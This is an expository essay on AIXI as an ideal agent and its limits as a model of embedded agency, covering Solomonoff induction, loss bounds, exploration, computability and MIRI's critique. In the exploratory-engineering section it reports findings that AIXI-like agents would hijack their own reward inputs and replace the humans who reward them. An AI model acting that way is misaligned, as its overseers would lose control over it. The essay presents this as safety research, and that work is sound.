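# AIXI as a model of embedded agency, and its limits

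## AIXI, Bayesian updating and embedded agents

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It learns by exact Bayesian updating over every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it picks the actions with the highest expected reward given what it has learned. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and published a book on it in 2005. Its account of learning goes back to Ray Solomonoff, whose *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) proposed assigning probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the length of the programs that print them.

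No computer could run AIXI, and its definition places the agent outside the world it acts on. Real agents, such as people and robots, have limited memory and time and are part of the world they act on. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a series of essays on such agents, later collected as a single article, *Embedded Agency* (2019). They used AIXI as their main point of contrast. Researchers still disagree about how much can be learned about limited agents inside the world from a model of an unlimited agent outside it. AIXI Labs, a research organisation announced in 2026, treats AIXI as the leading mathematical model of superintelligence, and its founding statement leaves open how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves.

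### The loop and Bayes' rule

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept made up of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. This repeats until the last cycle $m$. Rewards can be sparse. In a chess example from Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and percepts, and the agent's goal is to find the policy that yields the most reward.

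If the agent knew its environment, this would be pure planning, which decision theory had solved in principle by the 1950s. AIXI does not know its environment. It starts from a hypothesis space, a set of possible environments each with a prior probability, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Write $w_\nu$ for the prior probability of environment $\nu$, and $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ for the probability that $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1 \dots e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1 \dots a_t$. After $t$ cycles the new probability of $\nu$ is

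$$\frac{w_\nu\;\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\sum_\rho w_\rho\;\rho(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}$$

The numerator is the prior times the likelihood, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, suppose there are two hypotheses about a machine with one lever. The first, with prior probability 1/3, is that every pull gives a reward. The second, with prior probability 2/3, is that each pull has a 1/2 chance of giving a reward. If three pulls in a row give rewards, the likelihoods are 1 and 1/8, and multiplying them by the priors gives 1/3 and 1/12. After rescaling, the posterior probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5.

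Only percepts change the posterior probabilities of the agent's hypotheses. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) points out that the probability with which the agent chose its own actions is the same factor under every hypothesis, so it cancels. This kind of agent therefore learns from how the environment responds to its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

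### The universal prior

Bayes' rule doesn't specify a prior, and a prior that weights every hypothesis equally is useless for prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a learner trying to identify a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set, after seeing that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit those three facts, and exactly one nineteenth of them assign any given value to 0. A learner who began with equal weight on every function therefore considers all 19 values at 0 equally likely. Experience with earlier problems cannot supply the missing preference, because the same count applies to the sequence of problems, so the learner must start with some bias.

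Solomonoff's bias favours short programs. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an abstract computer that can run any program, and feed it a tape of coin flips. The chance that the first $\ell$ flips spell out a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$, which is a sum over all the programs that would make it do so:

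$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk means that anything may follow $x$. The sum leaves out any program that merely adds unused bits to a shorter one. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the probability. A string of a million ones gets a high weight because a short program prints it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself, so its weight is little more than its probability under fair coin flips.

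Another way to write this, closer to Bayes' rule, is as a weighted sum of probability assignments $\nu$, each with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. The two forms agree up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes, and most of the literature uses them interchangeably.

The choice of $U$ is left open. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed interpreter program, so changing the machine alters each weight by at most a constant factor, but a 100-bit interpreter makes that factor $2^{100}$. A pure predictor eventually sees enough data to outweigh it, but an agent that acts may not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" prior, from earlier work by Jan Leike and Hutter, under which the agent strongly believes that it will get zero reward forever if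 it departs from some arbitrary policy, and so has little reason ever to test that belief.

### The formula, read aloud

With these pieces Hutter can define AIXI in one line, which is easier to read in two steps. Write $e_i$ for the percept of cycle $i$, that is, for $o_i$ and $r_i$ together. The first step gives a weight $W$ to every complete history, from cycle 1 to the last cycle $m$:

$$W(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) \;=\; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

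In cycle $k$, the agent then takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\;W(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The sum in $W$ runs over programs $q$, each a candidate environment that receives the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$ and prints percepts. The condition under the sum admits only programs whose output matches the whole sequence $e_1 \dots e_m$, whose first $k-1$ entries are the percepts the agent has already received. A program that got any of those wrong is permanently excluded. This is Bayes' rule for deterministic hypotheses, whose likelihoods can only be 1 or 0. The rescaling step is omitted because dividing every action's score by the same number would not change their order. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

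The second formula is easiest to read from right to left. The square bracket in front of the weight is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, sums over percepts alternate with maximums over actions. The sum over $e_m$ averages over the final percept, and the maximum over $a_m$ picks the best final action given all that came before. These two steps repeat back to the present, where $\arg\max$ returns the best current action rather than its score. A chess program searches its tree of moves in much the same way, except that it plans against a hostile opponent where AIXI averages over percepts.

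The alternation matters because the agent will have seen percept $k$ by the time it chooses action $k+1$. Suppose two cycles remain and there are two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever either always gives 1, which has probability 0.4, or always gives 0. If the agent had to fix both pulls in advance, it would do best to pull left twice, for a total of 1.0. If it can see the first result before choosing the second pull, it should start with the right lever. With probability 0.4 it gets 1 twice, and otherwise it gets 0 and then switches to the left lever for 0.5, so its expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The formula therefore makes AIXI explore without a novelty bonus, but only when the expected gain from the information outweighs the immediate reward AIXI gives up to get it.

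AIXI is optimal only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on superintelligence written largely at Google DeepMind, no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. This follows almost directly from AIXI's definition. Stronger claims about how AIXI predicts and acts need theorems, the best known of which bounds its prediction loss relative to any computable predictor.

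### How far a computer can get

AIXI is uncomputable, but uncomputability comes in degrees, and much of the later argument turns on them.

A quantity is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired precision and then halt. It is lower semicomputable if some program can produce a series of increasing estimates that approaches it from below. The universal prior of a string $x$ is lower semicomputable because we can estimate it by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding $2^{-\ell}$ to a running total whenever a program of length $\ell$ has printed $x$. The total never decreases, but no program can determine in general how much it will still grow. That would require knowing which of the remaining programs will never print $x$, which is a version of the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program can solve it.

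Limit-computable quantities meet a still weaker condition. Their estimates may go up and down, provided that they eventually settle on the right value, and nothing signals that they have settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare this to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable. The probability of the next symbol is one rising total divided by another, so its estimates can move either way. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, since an ordinary computer cannot approach anything beyond that level.

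AIXI in its standard form is not limit-computable. Hutter had described its actions as limit-computable in the 2009 paper and again in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), but Leike and Hutter found two obstacles. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may swap places forever, and although either action would do, the tie can't be detected at any stage of the calculation. Second, when the agent's future has no end, the usual definition of value conditions on the agent surviving forever. An agent avoids both obstacles, and is limit-computable, if it settles for actions within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best and adds up its expected reward cycle by cycle. Talk of approximating AIXI with more and more computing power is best understood as referring to this version, though limit-computability doesn't establish how much power would be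 enough.

The universal prior has one more peculiarity. An ordinary probability measure divides the probability of a string among its continuations without remainder, so that the chance of output beginning with 00 equals the chance of 000 plus the chance of 001. But some programs print 00 and then nothing more, either because they halt or because they compute forever in silence. Their weight counts towards 00 and towards neither continuation. A probability assignment with room for such a shortfall is a semimeasure:

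$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

It would be convenient to throw the defective programs out, but no algorithm can tell which ones they are.

The missing probability can be interpreted in different ways, and the choice has consequences for an agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe two readings. In the first, the missing probability is the chance that the interaction ends, in effect that the agent dies. They give the example of an environment in which action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but carries a one-in-two chance of termination each time. If rewards in cycle $t$ are weighted by $2^{-t}$, a lifetime of action 1 is worth 1 and a lifetime of action 2 only 2/3. In the second reading, the missing probability represents ignorance, because some hypotheses have stopped making predictions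 and the agent has no basis for distributing their probability. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, so the second reading is at least as natural. One can also rescale the remaining predictions at each step so that they add up to one, but the rescaled prior is no longer lower semicomputable.

### Alexei and Emmy

Most guarantees for Bayesian agents rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis space and has a prior probability above zero. Leike and Hutter call this a rather weak assumption in AIXI's case, because the hypothesis space contains every computable environment and more. They are right about an agent outside a computable world. But AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so a world that contained AIXI, or a second agent like it, would not be among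 its hypotheses. Game theorists have a corresponding assumption for interacting agents, called a grain of truth, which requires each player to give some probability to what the others will really do. According to MIRI's 2018 essay *Embedded World-Models*, a modeller can usually just stipulate realizability, at the risk of being wrong, whereas a careless stipulation of a grain of truth may be self-contradictory.

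Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to contrast an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei, the one outside, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head the entire game and every other game it might turn out to be. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any inputs. He also doesn't need to think about himself, since nothing in the game can alter his brain. AIXI is the theory of agents like Alexei, which Demski and Garrabrant call dualistic. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, another 2025 paper by Wyeth and Hutter, likewise describes the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, because the environment cannot overwrite its policy.

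Emmy lives inside the world that she is trying to improve. She has no separate input and output channels, and her action is itself part of that world. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to compare it with the alternatives. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one exact hypothesis about it, let alone all of them. She can modify herself, which may make her better or worse. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and some of her parts may come to work against the rest.

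Demski and Garrabrant derive four marks of an embedded agent from Emmy: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts resemble those of the environment. They warn against treating these marks as separate. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel ends. They admit that they set AIXI up as a bit of a foil, but they also admire it. They feel it lets them really understand Alexei, and they would like to understand Emmy equally well.

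Opinions differ on how much an understanding of AIXI carries over to embedded agents. Cole Wyeth, in the series *AIXI Agent foundations*, argues that the theory of AIXI should be a central paradigm for studying agents, and that its reputed failures should be made precise, and can often be repaired, within the theory. Demski and Garrabrant hold that AIXI illuminates one aspect of real agents, approximate Bayesian updating over a good-enough hypothesis space, but that embedded agents must also solve problems of a different kind. The most sceptical position is that no ideal theory of this form, which defines the best reasoning regardless of whether any real agent could carry it out, can guide an agent that must reason inside the world.

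## The case that AIXI explains learning and acting under uncertainty

The case for AIXI begins with a theorem that bounds how far a Bayesian learner's predictions can ever fall behind those of any of its own hypotheses. The bound holds wherever the data come from. Demski and Garrabrant accept this theorem, as Hutter does.

### The loss bound

The theorem scores forecasts by log loss, under which a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what then happened loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A forecaster who was certain and right loses nothing, one who said fifty-fifty loses one bit either way, and one who gave the outcome a probability of 1 in 1,024 loses ten bits. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, so the losses along a sequence $x$ add up to $\log_2(1/\nu(x))$, where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that forecaster $\nu$ gave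 to the whole sequence.

A Bayesian learner forecasts with a mixture $\xi$ of its hypotheses. The probability it gives to $x$ is the sum of theirs, each multiplied by its prior weight:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)\;\ge\; w_h\,h(x)$$

The inequality holds for any hypothesis $h$ in the mixture, because a sum of terms that are never negative is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives the bound:

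$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{h(x)}+\log_2\frac{1}{w_h}$$

The left side is the learner's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of $h$. So the learner's total loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_h)$ bits. If $h$ has a prior of 1/1024, the difference is at most ten bits, however long the sequence is.

Suppose, for instance, that $h$ predicts every symbol with certainty and is always right, and that the learner puts the rest of its prior on the hypothesis that the symbols are fair coin flips. The learner loses about nine bits over the first ten symbols, after which it gives $h$ a probability of about 1/2. After twenty symbols that probability is 99.9%. From the eleventh symbol onwards, the learner loses less than one bit in total, however long the sequence runs.

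MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains the result by treating hypotheses as experts and their probabilities as trust. Each time an expert forecasts slightly better than the learner, the learner trusts it slightly more, so the learner ends up copying a consistently better expert before losing more than the allowance. None of the experts has to be right. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the sequence, as Ebtekar and colleagues allow in their version of the theorem.

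### Worlds that no program generates

Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable predictor, so a learner that uses it stays within a fixed number of bits of any forecasting program, though the number depends on the program.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, a philosophical assessment of the theory, separates two claims that the literature often conflates. The first, that the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, requires a computable source. The second, that the learner does about as well as any computable forecaster, requires only that its competitors be computable. Although the learner's hypotheses are programs, the second claim holds even if nature exceeds what any computer can calculate, and it plausibly covers every forecasting method that people can develop.

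No program can print a sequence whose odd-numbered symbols are all 0 and whose even-numbered symbols record, for one program after another, whether that program ever halts. But a very short program can predict 0 with certainty at the odd positions and assign equal probability to 0 and 1 at the even ones, for an average loss of half a bit per symbol. The total loss of Solomonoff's mixture will exceed that program's by at most a fixed number of bits, even though no computable hypothesis gets the whole sequence right. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI assumes all possible algorithms are computable but doesn't assume that the world is.

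But the fixed number can be large, because it is roughly the length of the competitor's program. A one-megabyte forecasting program could beat the mixture by up to eight million bits without violating the bound. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving the universal machine access to everything the forecaster already has, which they illustrate with a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A short command can then fetch a large piece of software, and the bound on that software's advantage falls to roughly the length of the command. They prove that a competitor's advantage over this mixture is limited, give or take a constant, to the information about the data that is in the competitor's code but not in the snapshot. A program that contained next year's sports results would win easily, but nobody can write such a program on purpose.

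The mixture is not itself computable, and no computable forecaster could give the same guarantee. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable forecaster, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence, so some other computable forecaster predicts every symbol correctly, while the first loses at least one bit at each step. Therefore, no computable forecaster can stay within a fixed distance of all the others. Hutter answers that AIXI is a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at. Sterkenburg objects that every program must fall short of this standard, and so loses the guarantee that was the reason for adopting it.

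### Why AIXI explores

A predictor receives evidence without giving anything up, but an agent may have to sacrifice reward to get it, as the example of the two levers showed. How much reward the agent should sacrifice depends on how much time it will have left to use what it learns.

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a pair of buttons, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Under both, the left button pays 0.5 per press. The right button pays nothing under the first hypothesis and 1 per press under the second. Pressing left for all $m$ remaining steps earns $0.5m$. If the agent presses right first, that single press settles which hypothesis is true. With probability 0.2 it has found the better button and earns $m$ altogether. With probability 0.8 it has wasted one step, and it earns 0.5 on each of the others. The expected total is

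$$0.2\,m+0.8\times 0.5\,(m-1)=0.6\,m-0.4$$

This is more than $0.5m$ exactly when $m > 4$. The two plans tie with four steps left. With a hundred left, exploring is worth 59.6 and the other plan is worth 50.

The same sum can be split into an immediate loss and a later gain. Pressing right has an expected immediate reward of 0.2, which is 0.3 less than pressing left. Every later step then has an expected reward of 0.6 instead of 0.5, because the agent will know which button to use. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. AIXI accounts for it by combining updating and planning. Updating determines what the agent would believe after each possible result, and planning counts in advance the reward the agent could expect from acting on those beliefs.

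When an agent has to explore, a low prior on the true hypothesis can also hurt it more than it would hurt a predictor. If the second hypothesis has weight $p$, the agent presses right only when $m$ is greater than $1/p-1$. A prior of 1/1024 would add at most ten bits to a predictor's total log loss, but it would keep the agent on the left button unless it had more than 1,023 steps to go. If the second hypothesis were true, an agent with fewer steps left would never find out.

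This kind of caution is sometimes desirable. If, under the first hypothesis, pressing right instead broke the machine and ended all reward, pressing right would be worth $0.2m$. This is less than $0.5m$ for every $m$, so the agent would never press that button, however long it had. Textbook reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, usually assumes ergodicity, which roughly means that an agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI Labs argues that we cannot even state the central problem of AI safety in theories with this assumption, because that problem is about traps, which an agent cannot escape. AIXI can represent traps, but theorems about how well its actions turn out need stronger assumptions than the loss bound does.

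### What defenders say the definition explains

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter lists more than a dozen traits of intelligence and argues that AIXI has all or most of them. Planning is built into its definition. He expects others to emerge, such as logical reasoning, which isn't explicit in the formula. He regards deduction as inference with probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and thinks AIXI would learn to reason logically if that helped it collect reward. He acknowledges that most of this is unproven. Even for prediction, the trait closest to Solomonoff's theory, he reports only weak results on how well AIXI performs when its reward depends on predicting correctly.

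Defenders have a stronger case for a shorter list, which starts with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The learner described earlier had seen a function take 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule "return the input" fits these examples, but so does the remainder when $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ is divided by 19. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer the first rule because it is accessible. One can easily write a program that settles on it after the first example. A program that settled on the cubic that early would need the equivalent of the other two examples built into it.

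Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity plays any part in this result. The proof of the loss bound requires only that each hypothesis have some positive weight, so it would also hold for weights unrelated to program length. Any prior also amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. Both points are correct and limit what the theory can claim, but a weak form of Occam's razor survives them. Because the weights cannot add up to more than one, only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight above any given positive level, and in any programming language nearly all long programs must start with very little weight. This doesn't show that the explanations people find simple are more likely to be true, and Ebtekar and colleagues don't claim that it does. They guarantee that no realistic alternative will do much better than the mixture, but not that the mixture will do well.

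The theory also explains how an agent can learn from a single history. Much of statistics assumes repeated samples from a fixed source, and many learning agents train on thousands of separate episodes. A person has one life, in which each action affects what happens later and nothing can be repeated. Few other theories of learning address agents in this position. The loss bound applies to individual sequences and needs no repetition, and AIXI plans over one uninterrupted interaction that runs to the last cycle.

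### Exploratory engineering

AIXI's defenders also use it to anticipate dangers. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare this use to what the engineer Eric Drexler named exploratory engineering, which means working out what physical law permits before anyone has the tools to build it. For example, Richard Feynman argued from known physics in 1959 that an encyclopaedia would fit on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Theorists did the calculations for spaceflight before Sputnik, and Turing described the powers and limits of computers several years before engineers built them.

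Muehlhauser and Hibbard restrict the comparison to variants of AIXI that a finite computer could run in principle, since AIXI itself is uncomputable and no one could build it. They also set aside whether approximating AIXI is a promising way to build intelligent machines, which some experts doubt. AIXI matters to them because it was the first model of general intelligent behaviour specified completely enough to support proofs about what classes of agent would do. Their closest precedent comes from computer security, where Butler Lampson used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the confinement problem, which researchers then began trying to solve.

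The best-known results concern agents that pursue reward. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their own inputs if they could. Muehlhauser and Hibbard liken them to the laboratory rats that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuitry and neglected to eat. Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey argued that such agents will generally find and alter whatever part of the environment produces their rewards. An agent that depended on human users for reward would try to replace them with something more reliable.

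Formal work of this kind can correct an expert's guess. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain. Hutter thought the robot would probably not hack its own reward system, because doing so would make it die early and lose reward in the long run, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. The analysis also led to proposed remedies. Dewey suggested agents that learn what to value from evidence about people's preferences. Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid hacking its rewards if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and maximises a utility function (a score for outcomes) that its designers define over its internal model of the world instead of over incoming rewards.

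Unlike physical laws, which limit every device, these theorems apply only to the kinds of agents they describe. They are a warning about real systems to the extent that those systems pursue reward over long periods. AIXI Labs expects increasingly powerful systems to do so but admits it has yet to establish this rigorously. A commenter on the organisation's announcement objects that developers use reward as a signal to bring about behaviour they want, and that they have settled on training in limited episodes with a fairly secure reward channel because this makes the signal work. On this view, AIXI predictably ignores what its designers meant by the reward, because it solves a problem in which the reward never had to communicate anything. The objection doesn't refute the theorems, but it suggests that developers have reasons to keep building systems to which the theorems don't apply.

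### Wyeth's modest stance

Three of the people defending AIXI here, Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar, now form the core team of AIXI Labs, a small non-profit in London that Wyeth founded. They do not all claim the same thing. Ebtekar has been looking for reasons to regard Solomonoff induction as the ideal form of inference. Wyeth provisionally takes what the announcement calls the "modest stance", that AIXI can represent the difficulties of aligning superintelligence and no simpler model can. Aligning superintelligence means getting AI systems far more capable than people to do what people intend.

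One can accept the modest stance without thinking that AIXI describes perfect reasoning. The announcement argues that the alignment problem arises only for highly general agents. People want to teach such an agent to act competently on their behalf and need to keep teaching it as they notice mistakes, but the agent may be able to interfere with the teaching. AIXI has the three things a model of this situation needs: an agent that can learn almost anything, a world with irreversible mistakes, and a channel through which the teaching arrives. The organisation says it would instead study efficient algorithms with proven guarantees if any existed for environments this general, but that demanding worst-case efficiency rules out too much.

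Wyeth adds a second argument in *The AIXI Perspective on AI Safety*, which opens by warning that his career incentives may bias him in AIXI's favour. He says that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about which parts of an AI system its designers can see and adjust. Some research represents the agent's situation as a causal diagram. He thinks this tempts researchers to assume that they can also inspect the agent's own picture of the world. At the other extreme, some researchers study the fine structure of neural networks during training and hope to control how they generalise by choosing the data. Wyeth worries that this approach is too detailed, since nobody knows how to specify the right generalisation in advance.

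AIXI suggests something in between, a learned predictor that is close to a black box combined with an explicit reward. Its hypotheses are programs that print the agent's percepts, and nothing in them is labeled "human". Even someone with full access to the programs could not reliably read off what they mean because, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. AIXI's choices depend on the combined forecasts of its hypotheses, and different programs can give the same forecasts. Wyeth concludes in *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory* that building a strong predictor is easier than understanding how it divides up the world.

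He thinks this picture has held up well. Developers first train a large neural network to predict text, which produces a powerful predictor that they understand poorly, and then train it further with rewards. He concedes that the fit is imperfect. AIXI plans by explicitly searching through possible futures, whereas training with rewards produces a policy whose planning, if any, is hidden inside the network. His framework may therefore overestimate what designers can access.

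A commenter on the post raises a more basic difficulty. AIXI pursues reward by definition, but a trained network may end up pursuing something else that correlated with reward during training. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, and the commenter thinks AIXI doesn't capture it. Wyeth replies that AIXI has to learn how its rewards arise, like everything else in its environment. If it initially gave too much weight to a badly mistaken hypothesis about their source, it might persistently act on that hypothesis and look from the outside much like a network with the wrong goal. The analogy covers only part of the worry, since the mistaken AIXI would still be trying to maximise reward, and Wyeth says he is confused about how far the analogy goes. One case that still troubles him is a system that comes to see itself as part of the physical world, and its rewards as just more physics,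 and stops caring about them. He writes that his remaining confusions feel "somewhat embedded agency shaped", though he isn't confident that embedded agency is the right way to think about them.

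## The case that embedded agents face problems of a different kind

Demski and Garrabrant accept much of the case for AIXI and don't criticize it for being uncomputable. In *Embedded World-Models* (MIRI, November 2018), they argue that an agent inside the world also has problems that AIXI doesn't have, and that approximating AIXI more closely will not solve them.

### The theorist and the programmer

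Demski and Garrabrant introduce the argument with an imaginary disagreement. A programmer complains that nobody would ever run a theorist's abstract model because it would take far too much computation. The theorist replies that the model is meant to help people understand something that will also matter in programs they do want to run, not to be run itself. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist and add that the answers to their own puzzles don't need to run either.

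The history of computer chess supports the theorist. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, recounts how Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because a player's move doesn't follow from the position the way one step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The search was far too long to run, and a computer beat the world champion only 47 years later, after several new ideas. But Shannon's program showed that Poe was wrong and gave later programmers something definite to approximate.

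Demski and Garrabrant argue that what makes a model intractable can also make it "too different from the phenomenon we're interested in". They want to understand agents that are smaller than their world, but AIXI can reason as it does only because it is much bigger than the world it reasons about.

*Unbounded analysis* gives a simpler example of the same problem. Suppose a program must build a more capable successor that will keep its goals. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate each candidate exactly. But a program that can do this must be larger than its successor, so the solution doesn't cover a successor more capable than the program that builds it, and giving the first program more computing power wouldn't change that.

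### From size to a different problem

The argument's first premise is that AIXI succeeds because it computes what every hypothesis predicts and does exact Bayesian updating over a hypothesis space that includes the true world. This is hard to dispute, since AIXI is defined that way.

The second premise is that an agent inside the world can't do the same. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, and therefore of the model itself. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent can't fit inside its own head. But a short description can cover something very large. A program can contain its own source code, as the programs in one of their examples do. Demski and Garrabrant also allow that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions. Such an agent would, in one sense, have the right hypothesis, but it couldn't work out most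 of what that hypothesis predicts, because it would have to compute the history of the whole world, including its own, with a small part of the world's resources.

So the argument depends more on computation than on memory. It is enough that Emmy can't work out the consequences of her hypotheses, whereas a standard Bayesian knows all the consequences of its beliefs. The claim that she can't store even one exact hypothesis is stronger than necessary.

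The last premise is that this leaves Emmy with a task that Bayes' rule doesn't cover. An agent can use the rule to update its beliefs once it has the probability of the evidence under every hypothesis. The rule doesn't determine how strongly the agent should believe a hypothesis whose predictions it hasn't worked out, or which predictions are worth working out.

Demski and Garrabrant therefore grant that AIXI explains one aspect of real agents. When a doctor revises her confidence in several diagnoses as test results come in, or orders a test because of what she might learn from it, AIXI is a good model of what she is doing and why it works. But they deny that the rest of an embedded agent's task is the same task with fewer resources.

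Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant worry that developers may build powerful AI systems while using the wrong basic concepts to think about them. They aren't predicting that the systems will break down for lack of a theory. "Embedded Agency" (2019) says that they don't imagine real systems causing trouble by being "bad at counterfactuals", and it notes that evolution produced human brains without understanding any of the problems of embedded agency. The success of an AI system therefore wouldn't refute their argument, any more than the success of the human brain does.

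### A test for a difference in kind

Demski and Garrabrant don't define "different in kind", but one precise reading is that a problem differs in kind from AIXI's if it doesn't arise for AIXI at all. Better approximations to AIXI don't address such a problem, because they improve only by behaving more like AIXI, which does nothing about it.

An agent with too little memory for all of AIXI's hypotheses differs from AIXI only in degree. If it has room for a thousand hypotheses, it can still use AIXI as a target by making its forecasts as close as possible to those of AIXI's full mixture. By contrast, suppose an agent has to bet on whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7, and has no time to calculate it. A probability of 1/10 seems reasonable. An agent with unlimited computing power would calculate the digit and give a probability of 0 or 1, but that doesn't explain why 1/10 was reasonable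 for the limited agent, or how much a half-finished calculation should change its probability.

Demski and Garrabrant list seven problems about modelling the world, and group others under decision-making, delegation to successors and conflict among an agent's parts. Their main problems fare as follows:

| Problem | Does AIXI have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The true world is not among the hypotheses | Not in a computable world | Its hypotheses cover every computable environment |
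| Other agents are as powerful as oneself | Yes | A second AIXI is not among its hypotheses |
| Uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs (logical uncertainty) | No | It has unlimited computing power |
| Switching between detailed and coarse models | No | It can always use the detailed one |
| Keeping one's goals when one's picture of the world changes (an ontological crisis) | No | Its goal is a number that it receives |
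| Locating oneself, and any copies of oneself, in the world | No | It stands outside the world |
| Working out what would happen if one acted differently | No | Its actions are inputs to every hypothesis |
| Trusting a more capable successor | No | It expects to remain AIXI |
| A measure of success that comes apart from what the designers wanted (Goodhart's law) | Yes | It maximises reward however the reward arises |
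| Parts that work against the whole | Partly | It has no working parts, but some of its hypotheses contain agents |

Most of the problems on the list pass the test, which supports Demski and Garrabrant, but Goodhart's law does not. AIXI has that problem in a very pure form, so its defenders can use it to study agents that seize control of their own rewards.

The problem of equally powerful agents also arises for AIXI, and theorists have made progress on it by changing the ideal agent. Wyeth and Hutter favour a variant called reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle. This oracle answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include agents like itself. They say its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear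 how it would handle an agent that repeatedly improves itself.

Whether embedded agents face problems of a different kind therefore depends on which ideal agent they are compared with. A new ideal agent can face problems that AIXI doesn't, but if it also has unlimited computing power, studying it won't show how to reason with too little computing power.

### Soares's two problems

Much of this argument was in place before 2018. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asked what problem an ideal agent is supposed to solve. Solomonoff's problem of induction is well defined once one chooses which environments to include, how to score predictions and how much weight to give each environment. Each of these choices is difficult for an agent inside its environment. Most programs don't contain the agent, so it would be strange to test the agent on them, but it is hard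 to define what it means for a program to contain an agent. It is also unclear whether the agent should get credit for building a new sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict.

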